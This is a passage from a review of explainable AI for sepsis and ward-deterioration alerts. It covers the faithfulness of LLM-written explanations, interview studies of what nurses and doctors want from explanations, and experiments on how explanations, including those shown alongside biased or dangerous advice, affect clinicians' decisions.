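The two were practically tied on faithfulness. The paragraphs gave the right name, value and direction for only about 72% of the factors they should have covered, although some of the misses may come from SHAP values that varied between runs. With a smaller language model, the text sometimes reported that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the record showed neither, which is worse on a ward than an unhelpful bar chart. A larger model was more reliable but still added facts that were not in its inputs.

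Yeo and colleagues found the same pattern when a language model wrote explanations from their named concepts or from Integrated Gradients. A language model that compared 50 pairs preferred the concept version 33 times to 15 for reasoning in clinical concepts, 32 to 18 for actionability, and 15 to 11 for faithfulness, with 24 ties on faithfulness. Four hospital clinicians who voted on the same comparison also leaned toward the concept version on the first two criteria and were nearly tied on faithfulness. Most of the concept version's advantage disappeared without the concept names.

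A language model used as a judge can check a paragraph against the list of attributions behind it, but it doesn't run the risk model, so it can't tell whether the list was right. If SHAP wrongly attributed a patient's risk to blood urea, a paragraph that repeated the error would look faithful. Clinicians who read the same text have the same limitation, so replacing the judge with a panel of doctors, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to do, would measure usefulness better, but not faithfulness.

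A random baseline would help here too. Researchers could give the language model a shuffled list of attributions, ask it for an explanation, and see whether the judge's score falls. If it hardly falls, the score measures the quality of the writing. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from any source, but neither study reports running this test. Researchers could also replace the readings named in the written explanation and rerun the risk model, which would give the explanation a comprehensiveness score like any other.

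### What published sepsis models offer

Most researchers who build clinical models add an existing explanation method, usually SHAP, to a model whose accuracy is the main result. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Sixty-four included some kind of explanation, usually a ranking of the inputs that mattered most to the model overall. Age, lactate, kidney function and drugs that raise blood pressure were often near the top.

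Such a ranking is the same for every patient. It can help a developer notice an absurd input, but knowing that age matters does not help a nurse who wants to know why a patient's risk has risen since noon. The rankings are also not fully independent, because 69 of the 75 studies used some version of MIMIC. If dozens of studies find that lactate is important, that finding is largely based on the same patients at one Boston hospital and the same staff decisions about when to order the test.

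*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, an attempt to raise the standard, gives authors and reviewers 14 items to report, grouped under purpose, clinical attributes, decision attributes and model attributes. It suggests metrics for the items, but researchers still have to choose among tests, and the results on MIMIC-III show that these can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

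Mazza and colleagues found few studies that connected an explanation to a risk threshold, a treatment decision, clinicians' behaviour or how a unit works. They judged 45 of the 75 studies to be at high risk of bias, and only three had tested a model prospectively.

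## Interviews with clinicians about the explanations they need

A faithfulness score shows whether an explanation reflects the model, but not whether a nurse or doctor has any use for it. To find that out, researchers have mostly asked them. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, were among the first to do this before a hospital had installed the model, and later studies often start from their results. (Sana Tonekaboni later led the work on FIT.)

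Researchers interviewed ten doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They asked the intensive care doctors to imagine an alarm warning that a patient they weren't worried about would have a cardiac arrest within minutes, and the emergency doctors to imagine a patient who looked well but whom the software ranked as high-risk.

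The doctors mostly saw an explanation as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which inputs a prediction was based on, so they could compare it with their own judgement and decide whether to return to the bedside, order a test or treat. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and which changes in the patient had led to the alarm. They expected some wrong predictions, and accepted them as long as they could see the reason, such as a missing piece of the patient's history. In an emergency, they had little use for examples of similar past patients, though these might help with a diagnosis.

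Much of this came from the interviewers, whose prepared questions asked whether it would help to see the model's confidence, the measurements that influenced it most, and similar patients. The doctors didn't want to see similar patients, so they weren't agreeing to everything, but agreeing to a suggestion is weaker evidence of a need than asking for something unprompted. Most of the doctors also knew machine learning fairly well already, and no nurses took part, although nurses receive most of the alerts on a ward.

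### Whom the later studies asked

Later studies included nurses, and two of them interviewed people who already used a warning system at work. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed users of Q-ADDS at two Brisbane hospitals. Like NEWS2, Q-ADDS turns one set of vital signs into a score. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed users of CONCERN at two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. CONCERN deliberately relies on staff behaviour, predicting deterioration from what nurses write and how often they chart, because nurses chart differently when they are worried.

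The other studies used invented patients or prototypes. Clark, Wragg and colleagues held two group interviews with intensive care staff in Bristol, England (*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, 2024). Rahman showed Australian intensive care staff alerts that warn of deterioration up to eight hours ahead (*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 2026). A Dresden study by Jung, Zerlik and colleagues tested a screen for software that recommends ventilator settings (*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*). Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues showed intensive care clinicians sets of example predictions from a model that forecasts heart rate (*INSIGHTS*, 2026).

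| Study | Nurses | Doctors | Had used the system at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | 0 | 10 | No |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 8 | 9 (one a physician assistant) | Yes, for one to six months |
| Blythe and colleagues | 8 | 7 | Yes |
| Clark and colleagues | 4 | 3 | No |
| Rahman | 7 | 7 | No |
| Jung and colleagues | 4 | 4 | No |
| Eini Porat and colleagues | 3 clinicians, roles not given | | No |

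In a further 15 interviews, clinicians with critical care experience commented on mock-up screens for eCART scores.

Clinicians made the requests below most often or in most detail. Researchers usually draw attributions for a time series as a heat map, with a row for each variable, a column for each time, and darker cells for larger shares of the prediction. Such a map would meet few of these requests without changes.

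### Trends rather than single values

Clinicians in nearly every study asked for trends. A Bristol doctor told Clark and colleagues that "it's all about the trend". A Brisbane registrar, a doctor in specialist training, told Blythe and colleagues that trends matter because a fast pulse may be normal for one patient and new in another. Q-ADDS cannot show the difference, because it scores each set of readings separately.

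Ten of the 14 clinicians in Rahman's study wanted explanations to show physiological trends rather than routine facts such as length of stay. Staff already know that patients who stay longer are at higher risk, but length of stay was often the top factor in one set of explanations that Brankovic and colleagues checked. Clinicians who saw the eCART mock-ups also wanted to see the score's trend, since a high score that is falling needs less attention than one that is rising.

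A heat map alone doesn't meet this request, because a dark cell for respiration at 19:40 could mean either that the rate had jumped from 18 to 26 or that it had been 26 all day. Plotting the readings above the cells would show which had happened.

### The patient's own normal range

Staff also wanted the software to account for what is normal for each patient. A junior doctor in Brisbane described a patient whose systolic blood pressure is usually 95 and who feels well. When it drops to 89, below the alert threshold of 90, a nurse has to notify the doctor in the middle of the night. Others mentioned patients with chronic lung disease whose oxygen saturation is always low, and patients with septic shock whose blood pressure will stay low for some hours while treatment takes effect.

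Repeated alerts of this kind could harm patients as well as waste time. Blythe and colleagues give the example of an older patient who has just had a stroke. High blood pressure is an expected response for the first day or two, and alerts about it may push staff to lower it too fast.

Some doctors wanted to change a threshold and see the score recalculated without the reading that didn't worry them. In effect, this would let them make their own counterfactual explanation and see whether anything else was wrong. But three other doctors warned against relaxing the criteria for emergency calls just because a score was high and unchanging, since these patients are still at risk.

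A heat map can meet this request only if its reference input is the patient's own usual readings. If the reference were an average patient, a blood pressure of 89 would stand out at every update. The patient's usual readings may predate the admission, so the software would need older records, or someone would have to enter the readings.

### Grouping by organ system

There is less evidence that clinicians want explanations grouped by organ system. One Bristol doctor adds up a patient's problems by organ system when reading the charts, and suggested a flag showing that "brain and cardiovascular" problems were holding a patient back. A second doctor agreed. They were discussing whether a patient was ready to leave intensive care, not an alarm. Clark and colleagues recommend organ systems partly because staff already use them when they talk to each other.

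The first eCART mock-ups showed separate scores for problems such as sepsis and respiratory failure, but the designers replaced them with one general score after seven interviews. This doesn't rule out grouping the reasons for a single score, which is a different design.

A heat map could easily meet this request by grouping its rows by organ system. The software could also add up the shares in each group to give one number per system, though the shares for a falling blood pressure and a recovering pulse might then cancel out.

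### A short answer first, with more on request

Staff have little time for any one alert. The larger of the two Brisbane hospitals had about 150,000 deterioration alerts in 2019, from about 116,000 admissions. Seven of Rahman's 14 participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. The Bristol group wanted a basic summary that they could click on for more detail. They wanted it inside software they already used, because staff are tired of switching between systems.

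Jung and colleagues built two screens for software that recommends ventilator settings. The first showed, beside each recommended setting, how certain the software was and a warning if any input looked unusual. The second showed which inputs had been available, how important each one was, and a simplified rule that approximated the recommendation. Both doctors and nurses liked the first screen. When shown three ways of presenting the importance of the inputs, both groups chose a bar chart of the seven most important inputs.

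One of the two rejected charts was a heat map, with a row for each of the seven inputs and a column for each recent recommendation. It was modelled on a display in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023). The doctors thought it would help researchers but didn't belong in daily work, and the nurses had no interest in it. A map of all the readings behind a single alert would be far larger, so a heat map would probably be a poor first screen.

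Clinicians interviewed by Eini Porat and colleagues said, after seeing example predictions, that they could not fully understand individual predictions without the importance of each input, the model's weights or an "importance heatmap". But they were trying to work out how a model behaved, with no patient waiting, so a heat map may be more useful for choosing or checking a model than for responding to its alerts.

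The Dresden doctors unanimously rejected the simplified rule. They objected partly because it was easy to understand, which made the model look simpler than it was and might teach inexperienced staff rules that nobody had validated. Rudin similarly argues that an approximation can mislead readers about the model. The researchers dropped the rule from the nurses' session after the doctors rejected it, so the nurses' view of it is unknown.

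A short list of inputs can also hide a fault in the model. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, an interview study about devices that automatically adjust their stimulation of the nervous system, found that clinicians' trust didn't depend on seeing the whole algorithm. But some worried that models rely on statistical artefacts instead of the disease. If a screen lists only inputs that make clinical sense, clinicians at the bedside won't notice that the model relies on an artefact.

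### A pointer to action

An input can strongly affect a model's prediction without helping the clinician who reads the explanation. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of age, which doesn't help if staff would do the same for a patient of any age. A Dresden doctor who saw the bar chart of important inputs asked what consequences to draw from it.

Clinicians disagree about how much the software should direct their response to a patient. In Brisbane, nurses cared more about recommendations on how to respond to each score than about probabilities. But the most common complaint among experienced nurses was that colleagues followed fixed responses without asking why the patient had changed. Several had seen staff do nothing about a worrying patient because the score was still below the threshold. The nurses seem to want help choosing a response without being bound by a rule.

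Suggesting a diagnosis is riskier. Three of Rahman's participants wanted a more detailed analysis of possible causes, and one of them wanted the alert to name sepsis from the start. But a nurse educator in Brisbane had seen colleagues fixate on sepsis when the cause was something else. Blythe and colleagues therefore recommend that software not suggest diagnoses until someone has examined the patient. The Bristol staff preferred a list of options to an instruction, though one doctor worried about not thinking of a fourth option after seeing three. The CONCERN users also differed on whether they wanted a recommended action at all.

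Clinicians were more supportive of explanations that prompt a check. Twelve of Rahman's 14 participants said that an explanation should lead them to review the patient and weigh the explanation with everything else they know. The Brisbane nurses, for example, wanted colleagues to see whether the oxygen mask fitted and whether the patient would breathe more easily sitting up before assuming that something worse was happening.

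A heat map helps a nurse a little in deciding what to do, because she can repeat the reading in the darkest cell. But it doesn't separate the rows she can act on from those she can't. Removing age and length of stay, which she can't change, would make the map more useful to her but less faithful to the model.

### Uncertainty and missing data

The Toronto doctors considered a certainty score a kind of explanation, and some wanted the software to report a prediction only when the certainty was very high, to reduce alarms. Six of Rahman's participants wanted to see the certainty or the potential for bias.

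It isn't obvious what certainty means here, because a predicted risk is already a probability. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, a paper that turns the Toronto findings into engineering tasks, separate several things that a doctor might mean:

- Calibration concerns whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 0.30 deteriorate.
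- Some patients are hard to predict, however good the model is.
- The model may have learned from few patients like this one, so its estimate could be far off.

The last of these is the most useful to a nurse, because it gives her a reason to rely more on her own examination. Bakumenko and colleagues suggest that software should leave the decision to people when its uncertainty is too high. A deterioration alarm that did this would need to display a message, because staff could otherwise take its silence to mean that it had found nothing wrong.

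Clinicians also wanted to know about the data. In Brisbane, a single unusually high respiration rate could set off an unnecessary alert. The Dresden screen warned of unusual inputs and listed which inputs had been available. The doctors chose the most detailed version of that list, which gave each value and its time of measurement, and insisted that they, not the software, should decide whether a value was too old. The nurses chose a version with ticks and crosses. If the model were still using a noon lactate result at 3 a.m., only the doctors' version would show it.

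A heat map usually doesn't show the model's uncertainty or the age of the data, and it can colour a value carried forward from an earlier measurement as if it were new. Greying out the cells without a new measurement would show which values were carried forward. One clinician who saw the eCART mock-ups suggested also greying out laboratory results more than a day old.

### Different views for nurses and physicians

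Doctors and nurses differed most clearly in Dresden, where the doctors rated the detailed screen as suitable for clinical work and the nurses mostly didn't, although they had no trouble understanding the chart of important inputs. Jung and colleagues suggest that nurses make frequent, rapid adjustments at the bedside, while doctors fit the software's output into a wider diagnosis. In Brisbane, doctors wanted the probability of a future event, such as the heart and lungs starting to fail, whereas nurses wanted advice on how to respond. One senior nurse doubted that many clinicians, especially beginners, think in terms of probabilities.

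However, the comparison in Dresden was uneven because all four doctors had helped to develop the system, whereas the nurses were new to it and had little or no experience with AI. The doctors might have wanted more detail because they knew the project. Schwartz and colleagues, who interviewed about twice as many people and asked about a system in use, found that nurses and prescribers gave largely similar answers about trust.

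Experience may matter as much as profession. Some of Rahman's participants thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did, and the Brisbane clinicians thought a score helped most at the start of a career. The same person's needs may also vary, from a ranked list when deciding whom to see first to the detail at the bedside.

A layered screen would let each reader choose how much to read, so the hospital would not have to decide what nurses and doctors want. Anything a nurse must see, such as a warning about a faulty reading, would have to be on the first layer. A heat map on the second layer might occasionally help a doctor, but most nurses would probably never open it. Developers would use it more. Bienefeld and colleagues worked with 112 developers and clinicians on software for neurocritical care and found that developers wanted to understand the model, whereas clinicians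 wanted to know whether its output was clinically plausible.

### When two explanations of one alert disagree

Rahman studied how clinicians react when two methods explain the same alert differently, which the other studies did not examine. The 14 participants worked in adult, children's and newborn intensive care in five Australian states and territories, and half had more than 20 years' experience. Each had an online interview of 45 to 60 minutes between February and July 2024. The alert came from a Queensland model that predicts when a patient's readings will set off the hospital's early warning system. It was apparently the same model that Brankovic and colleagues had audited.

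The participants saw a prototype that showed two real patients' diagnoses and their vital signs for the past 24 hours. For each patient, it also listed the three factors that contributed most to the prediction according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, one method ranked first the vital sign that later set off the alarm, and the other method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign, but at different ranks.

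The disagreement did not concern the participants much as long as the alert was right. They would examine the patient anyway, and some said that different evidence often leads doctors to the same conclusion. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take a correct warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because finding the cause is the staff's job.

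However, the researchers had chosen two scenarios in which the alert was right, to see whether staff would dismiss a correct prediction because of a flawed explanation. On a ward, most alerts are false and nobody knows in advance which ones, so a nurse can't establish that an alert is right before deciding whether the disagreement matters. Suppose one method attributes the bowel surgery patient's alert to her respiration rate and another attributes it to the gap in the nursing notes. The first explanation gives the nurse a reason to count the breaths again, while the second suggests that the nurse could ignore the alert. The study couldn't show how often nurses would choose wrongly in this situation.

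The participants also cared about the content of explanations. Twelve said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking, and a senior doctor preferred one of the two methods because it fitted "my ground truth". If clinicians choose between explanations in this way, they will favour the more plausible one, whether or not it is faithful to the model, and will seldom learn anything they didn't already believe. A few participants, however, said a plausible explanation could make them reconsider.

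Rahman also concludes that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once staff have seen it predict well. Eleven participants said their trust would depend on repeated use and results. But they were predicting their own behaviour, because none of them had used an AI warning tool at work and three had only paper charts. The CONCERN users had one to six months' experience. They still trusted the system more when it agreed with their impression of the patient, and a physician said a change in colour was a good moment to look at what had caused it. Nobody has tested the claim directly by interviewing the same clinicians before a tool arrives and again a year later.

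### What clinicians say and what they do

The seven studies in the table interviewed 74 people in total, with no more than 17 in any one study. Interviews with so few people can reveal a need, because one nurse can describe a problem that no designer had thought of, but they are a poor way to measure how common that need is. If 19% of all clinicians disagreed with a statement, a random group of 14 would still all agree with it about 5% of the time (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05).

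The participants weren't chosen at random, either. Researchers found them through email, colleagues' recommendations and existing collaborations, so people interested in the subject were more likely to take part. Clark and colleagues could not interview any consultants, the most senior doctors in a British hospital, because of staff shortages. The interviews also leave out people who were too busy for a 35-minute conversation, and who may be too busy to read an explanation.

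What clinicians say about a model can also stay the same whichever examples they see. Eini Porat and colleagues interviewed three clinicians, who compared three sets of example predictions chosen in different ways. The clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever set they saw, including examples picked at random, from which they learned almost nothing. Their observations about the examples were more informative. One clinician who saw the researchers' own selection worked out that the model relied too heavily on the three most recent time steps, which matched how the researchers had built it.

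Watching clinicians at work is one way to learn about needs they don't state. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes how intensive care teams reached decisions about patients with sepsis, based on observing their morning rounds and interviewing some team members afterwards for 10 to 20 minutes. This approach shows which decisions are difficult and what information staff look for, but not how they would use an explanation, because the teams had none.

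In an earlier study by Jung and colleagues, clinicians viewed counterfactual explanations positively. But in the same group's ventilation study, neither the doctors nor the nurses wanted counterfactual explanations or any others more complex than those already on the screen.

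## Experiments on how explanations affect clinicians' judgement

In experiments, researchers show everyone the same patients and record each participant's decisions or ratings, whereas in interviews clinicians describe what they would do. Most experiments on explanations in medicine collect ratings. Fewer record decisions, and even fewer include wrong advice, although most alerts on a ward are false.

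### Rating three kinds of explanation for one alert

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, ran the rating experiment most similar to a ward alarm. They trained an LSTM on 284,302 admissions in Chicago to predict, from 55 inputs, whether a ward patient would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients (an attribution), CoMTE (a counterfactual) and Anchors (a rule). Thirty-nine clinicians in Chicago and Madison, Wisconsin, completed the survey, 21 of them nurses. Another 23 started but didn't finish, so the results reflect only people willing to complete a survey of about 48 minutes.

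Each clinician worked through five cases:

1. She read that the model had flagged the patient as high-risk, and looked at a table of readings over time.
2. She ranked the five readings that she thought best showed the danger.
3. She saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order. After each, she could change her ranking. She also rated, from −2 to 2, how far she agreed that the explanation had increased her trust in the prediction and her understanding of the model, and that she understood the explanation itself.

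In the paper's example, the attribution gave the most weight to the patient's supplemental oxygen about 26 hours after admission. The counterfactual showed that a slower pulse, slower breathing, less supplemental oxygen and a higher systolic pressure would together have taken the patient out of the riskiest 5%. The rule listed a lactate above 1.4, any supplemental oxygen, a respiration rate above 20 and a pulse above 92, with the time of each reading.

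| Average over all cases | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the top-five ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored highest on every measure, but the gaps were small. After adjusting for the case, the order and the clinician, Brown and colleagues estimated that attributions scored 0.17 higher than counterfactuals on trust, equivalent to one answer in six being a step higher. The lead on trust was larger when clinicians rated each type again at the end of the survey, but it could more easily have been due to chance because there were fewer answers. Clinicians' written comments differed more between the two types, with 15 of 24 comments on attributions positive and 15 of 23 on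 counterfactuals negative.

The design also favoured attributions. The attribution screen showed the five inputs with the largest shares, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so it always included every input those explanations used. The table of readings showed only 13 of the model's 55 inputs, which Brown and colleagues chose because they appeared in one of the explanations, so clinicians couldn't rank any other reading first. This probably made all the explanations look more sensible than they would on a ward.

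A bigger limitation is that every case was a plausible alert. Brown and colleagues took five patients from the riskiest 5%, altered some of their readings to make them look worse, and had Matthew Churpek, whose group built eCARTv5, check that they were realistic and seemed high-risk. The altered patients have no real outcomes, and clinicians saw no alerts they should have rejected, so the survey can't show whether the added trust was deserved. If attributions raise trust in false alerts as much as in plausible ones, the explanation that did best in the survey would do the most harm on a ward where 12 of every 13 alerts are false.

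The changes in ranking have the same problem. They show that explanations influenced what clinicians considered important, and Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations can improve decisions. But a clinician who ranks extra oxygen higher after seeing an explanation may have noticed something she had missed, or she may just be copying the explanation.

The preferences about length are easier to use and agree with what clinicians say in interviews. Thirty of the 39 wanted only the top few inputs with their shares, and 32 of 38 wanted only the most important conditions in a rule. Eighteen wanted more than one type of explanation together. Physicians' average rating of how important explanations are rose from 1.50 to 1.89 after they saw them, while nurses' stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is less likely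 to change.

### Preferences for charts and text

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, found a similar order of preference among 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff. They showed each person a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and an Anchors rule for the same patient, from a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure in people living at home. Most participants preferred SHAP because the chart was easy to read. Participants valued the counterfactual for suggesting possible actions and found the rule superficial. Haas and colleagues warn against reading the counterfactual as treatment advice. The evidence is weak because it rests on one patient and seven laboratory values, but it suggests that Brown's result was not specific to Integrated Gradients.

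Clinicians may simply like bar charts. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted occlusion explanations more than SHAP. Once the researchers took format into account, only occlusion written as text beat SHAP drawn as a chart, so the preference was probably for text. In Brown's survey, the rule was the only explanation in text, and it came last on trust. Format matters, but these two results don't support a general rule for choosing between text and charts.

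A study published in January 2026 compared three ways of drawing the same explanations. The researchers trained a random forest on seven hours of readings from 4,608 critically ill patients to predict who would soon need a breathing tube, one form of deterioration. They drew the SHAP values as a force plot over time (which shows inputs pushing the risk up or down), a bar chart over time and a heat map. They asked 206 clinicians, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, to answer comprehension questions and rate the drawings. The heat map came out as the most useful.

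The doctors and nurses in Dresden had the opposite opinion of their heat map. The intubation model had only ten variables, so a map with one column per hour would need 70 cells, and the clinicians recruited through Prolific had no patient waiting. The two maps also showed different things, since each column of the Dresden map stood for a past recommendation. The intubation study again measured usefulness by clinicians' own opinions, so it doesn't show whether the heat map would have helped them notice a wrong prediction.

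### How far advice moves an estimate

Experiments on decisions often measure the weight that a person gives to advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of deteriorating, the model puts it at 50%, and she changes her estimate to 30%, the weight she gave the model's estimate is (30 − 20) / (50 − 20), or a third. A weight of 0 means that she did not change her estimate, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the model's.

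Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, used this measure on a task close to judging deterioration. Thirty-two physicians in Vienna read the paper records of 59 real patients who were critically ill on ordinary wards. They estimated each patient's chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, and estimated again. They believed two AI systems were advising them, but both gave the same estimate for a given patient. One also showed a chart of the factors behind it. The physicians had four hours for all 59 patients and typically spent about three minutes on each.

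The median weight on advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians kept their original figure in 30% of cases and typically moved halfway to the computer's figure in the rest. Laxar and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of 0.2, so it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

Eight months or more after the sessions, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with explanations and 4 to the one without. But the researchers had made up the explanations, using charts that mixed real factors with fictional ones and gave them random sizes. The physicians therefore remembered a meaningless explanation as a reason for trust, though it hadn't made them follow the advice more closely at the time.

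This doesn't prove that good explanations have no effect on decisions. Some physicians rightly questioned the factors in the charts. The task also differs from responding to a ward alarm, because everyone knew that the patients were already critically ill. The researchers didn't compare the final estimates with what happened to the patients, so the experiment can show how much the advice changed people's estimates, but not whether it made them more accurate.

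Clinicians may well be more influenced by explanations they find easier to use. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than when they saw the result alone or with SHAP values. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, they gave the result alone 60, the result with SHAP 69, and the version that added a clinical interpretation 73. This fits the earlier finding that a language model's paragraph seemed far more useful than the SHAP values behind it, without being more faithful. Greater acceptance harms patients when the advice is wrong, so a developer can't count it as a benefit without knowing how often the advice is right.

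### Choosing drug doses for sepsis

A group at Imperial College London tested explanations of treatment advice for sepsis. Patients with sepsis often need fluid through a drip and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and doctors disagree about the doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose both doses for real patients from MIMIC-III, shown on a computer screen. Depending on the case, a doctor saw the patient's data alone or with one addition, which was either the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, a dose recommended by software called the AI Clinician, or that recommendation with an explanation.

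| What the doctors saw | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed the doses doctors chose, compared with doctors who saw only the data, but adding an explanation had no further measurable effect. Doctors took about 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 without it, so they can't have studied it for long.

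The explanation may have been of little use to the doctors. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and has a recommended dose for each group. The explanation listed the five readings in which the patient was most like the average member of the group. That helps to show why the software put the patient in the group, but not why people in that group should get 200 ml of fluid rather than 50 ml. Several doctors said the listed readings made no physiological sense. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a better explanation couldn't have worked.

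Nobody knows the right doses in sepsis, so the study couldn't measure whether the doctors' choices improved. Its main lesson for deterioration alerts is that clinicians may follow a number about as readily with a list of reasons as without one. That lesson applies only partly, because a doctor choosing a dose can compare a specific figure with her own, while a nurse who gets an alert has to decide whether to act at all.

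### Dangerous advice at a simulated bedside

A later experiment by the Imperial group included dangerous AI advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they did an examination and chose doses, then saw the AI's doses on a large screen with four kinds of explanation and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

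The researchers invented all the recommendations. Each physician saw four reasonable ones and two dangerous ones, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose infected heart valves were leaking. Physicians stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92% of the dangerous ones. The paper's summary compares this 92% with the 29%, but the 29% leaves out requests for a senior opinion. Physicians asked for one after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the gap is at most 56 points when both figures include these requests.

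If ward staff could sort alerts as well as these physicians sorted doses, they would dismiss 822 of the 990 false alerts in the earlier example and 23 of the 80 true ones. About one in four of the remaining alerts would be true, instead of one in 13, but staff would have dismissed alerts for 23 patients who were about to deteriorate. Real staff would probably do worse, because the researchers deliberately made the dangerous doses extreme, and false alerts are not so obvious.

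We can't tell from the 83% whether the explanations helped the physicians spot the dangerous doses, because the experiment had no group without explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, looked for indirect evidence in the 19 physicians whose eye movements the glasses could record. If the explanations helped physicians recognise the dangerous advice, physicians should have looked at them more when the advice was dangerous. They did look at the AI screen more, fixing their gaze on it 962 times on average when the advice was dangerous and 704 times when it was safe, but most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations 94 times on average when the advice was dangerous and 75 times when it was safe, a difference too small to rule out chance with 19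 people. They also didn't go back to the chart or the monitor more often when the advice was dangerous.

A simpler reason the explanations couldn't have helped much is that, for a given patient, the researchers showed the same ones with the safe dose and the dangerous one, to avoid adding another variable. Nobody can use an explanation to tell good advice from bad if it is identical for both. The physicians presumably caught the dangerous doses by comparing them with the doses they had already chosen. This suggests that asking clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the model's would be a cheap safeguard for hospitals. It would be hard to do this with an alarm, since the alarm is often what prompts someone to think about the patient.

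The simulation also tested pressure from a colleague. In one of the two dangerous cases, the researcher playing the nurse tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the dangerous dose to accepting it.

### Wrong advice with an obviously bad reason

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best direct test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed a written case and a chest X-ray for each of nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Both the decision and the kind of data therefore differ from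 those involved in a deterioration warning.

Clinicians first saw two patients each without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Jabbour and colleagues randomly chose 226 clinicians to also see explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0% (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
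|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model, and explanations recovered only about a fifth of the loss. The 95% confidence interval for this recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations may have made the loss slightly worse or recovered as much as two-thirds of it.

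On these averages, the model without explanations would do more harm than good if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased (11.3 × 0.2 ≈ 2.9 × 0.8). With explanations, the threshold would be about one in three. That would be a worthwhile gain, but the uncertainty in both rows is large enough that it may not be real.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour said in an interview in The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. The same article reports that accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have.

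Cinà and colleagues would object to applying this result to vital signs, because a highlighted patch of an X-ray is much harder to interpret than "length of stay: 9 days", and they have a point. A clinician might take a highlighted bone for a sloppy heat map over the lung, but couldn't misread a list of named readings that way, so explanations of a ward alarm could do better. However, clinicians in the survey had no other patients competing for their time, and most clinicians on a ward will see reasons that are less plainly wrong than the survey's. I expect those two differences to make explanations less helpful on a ward.

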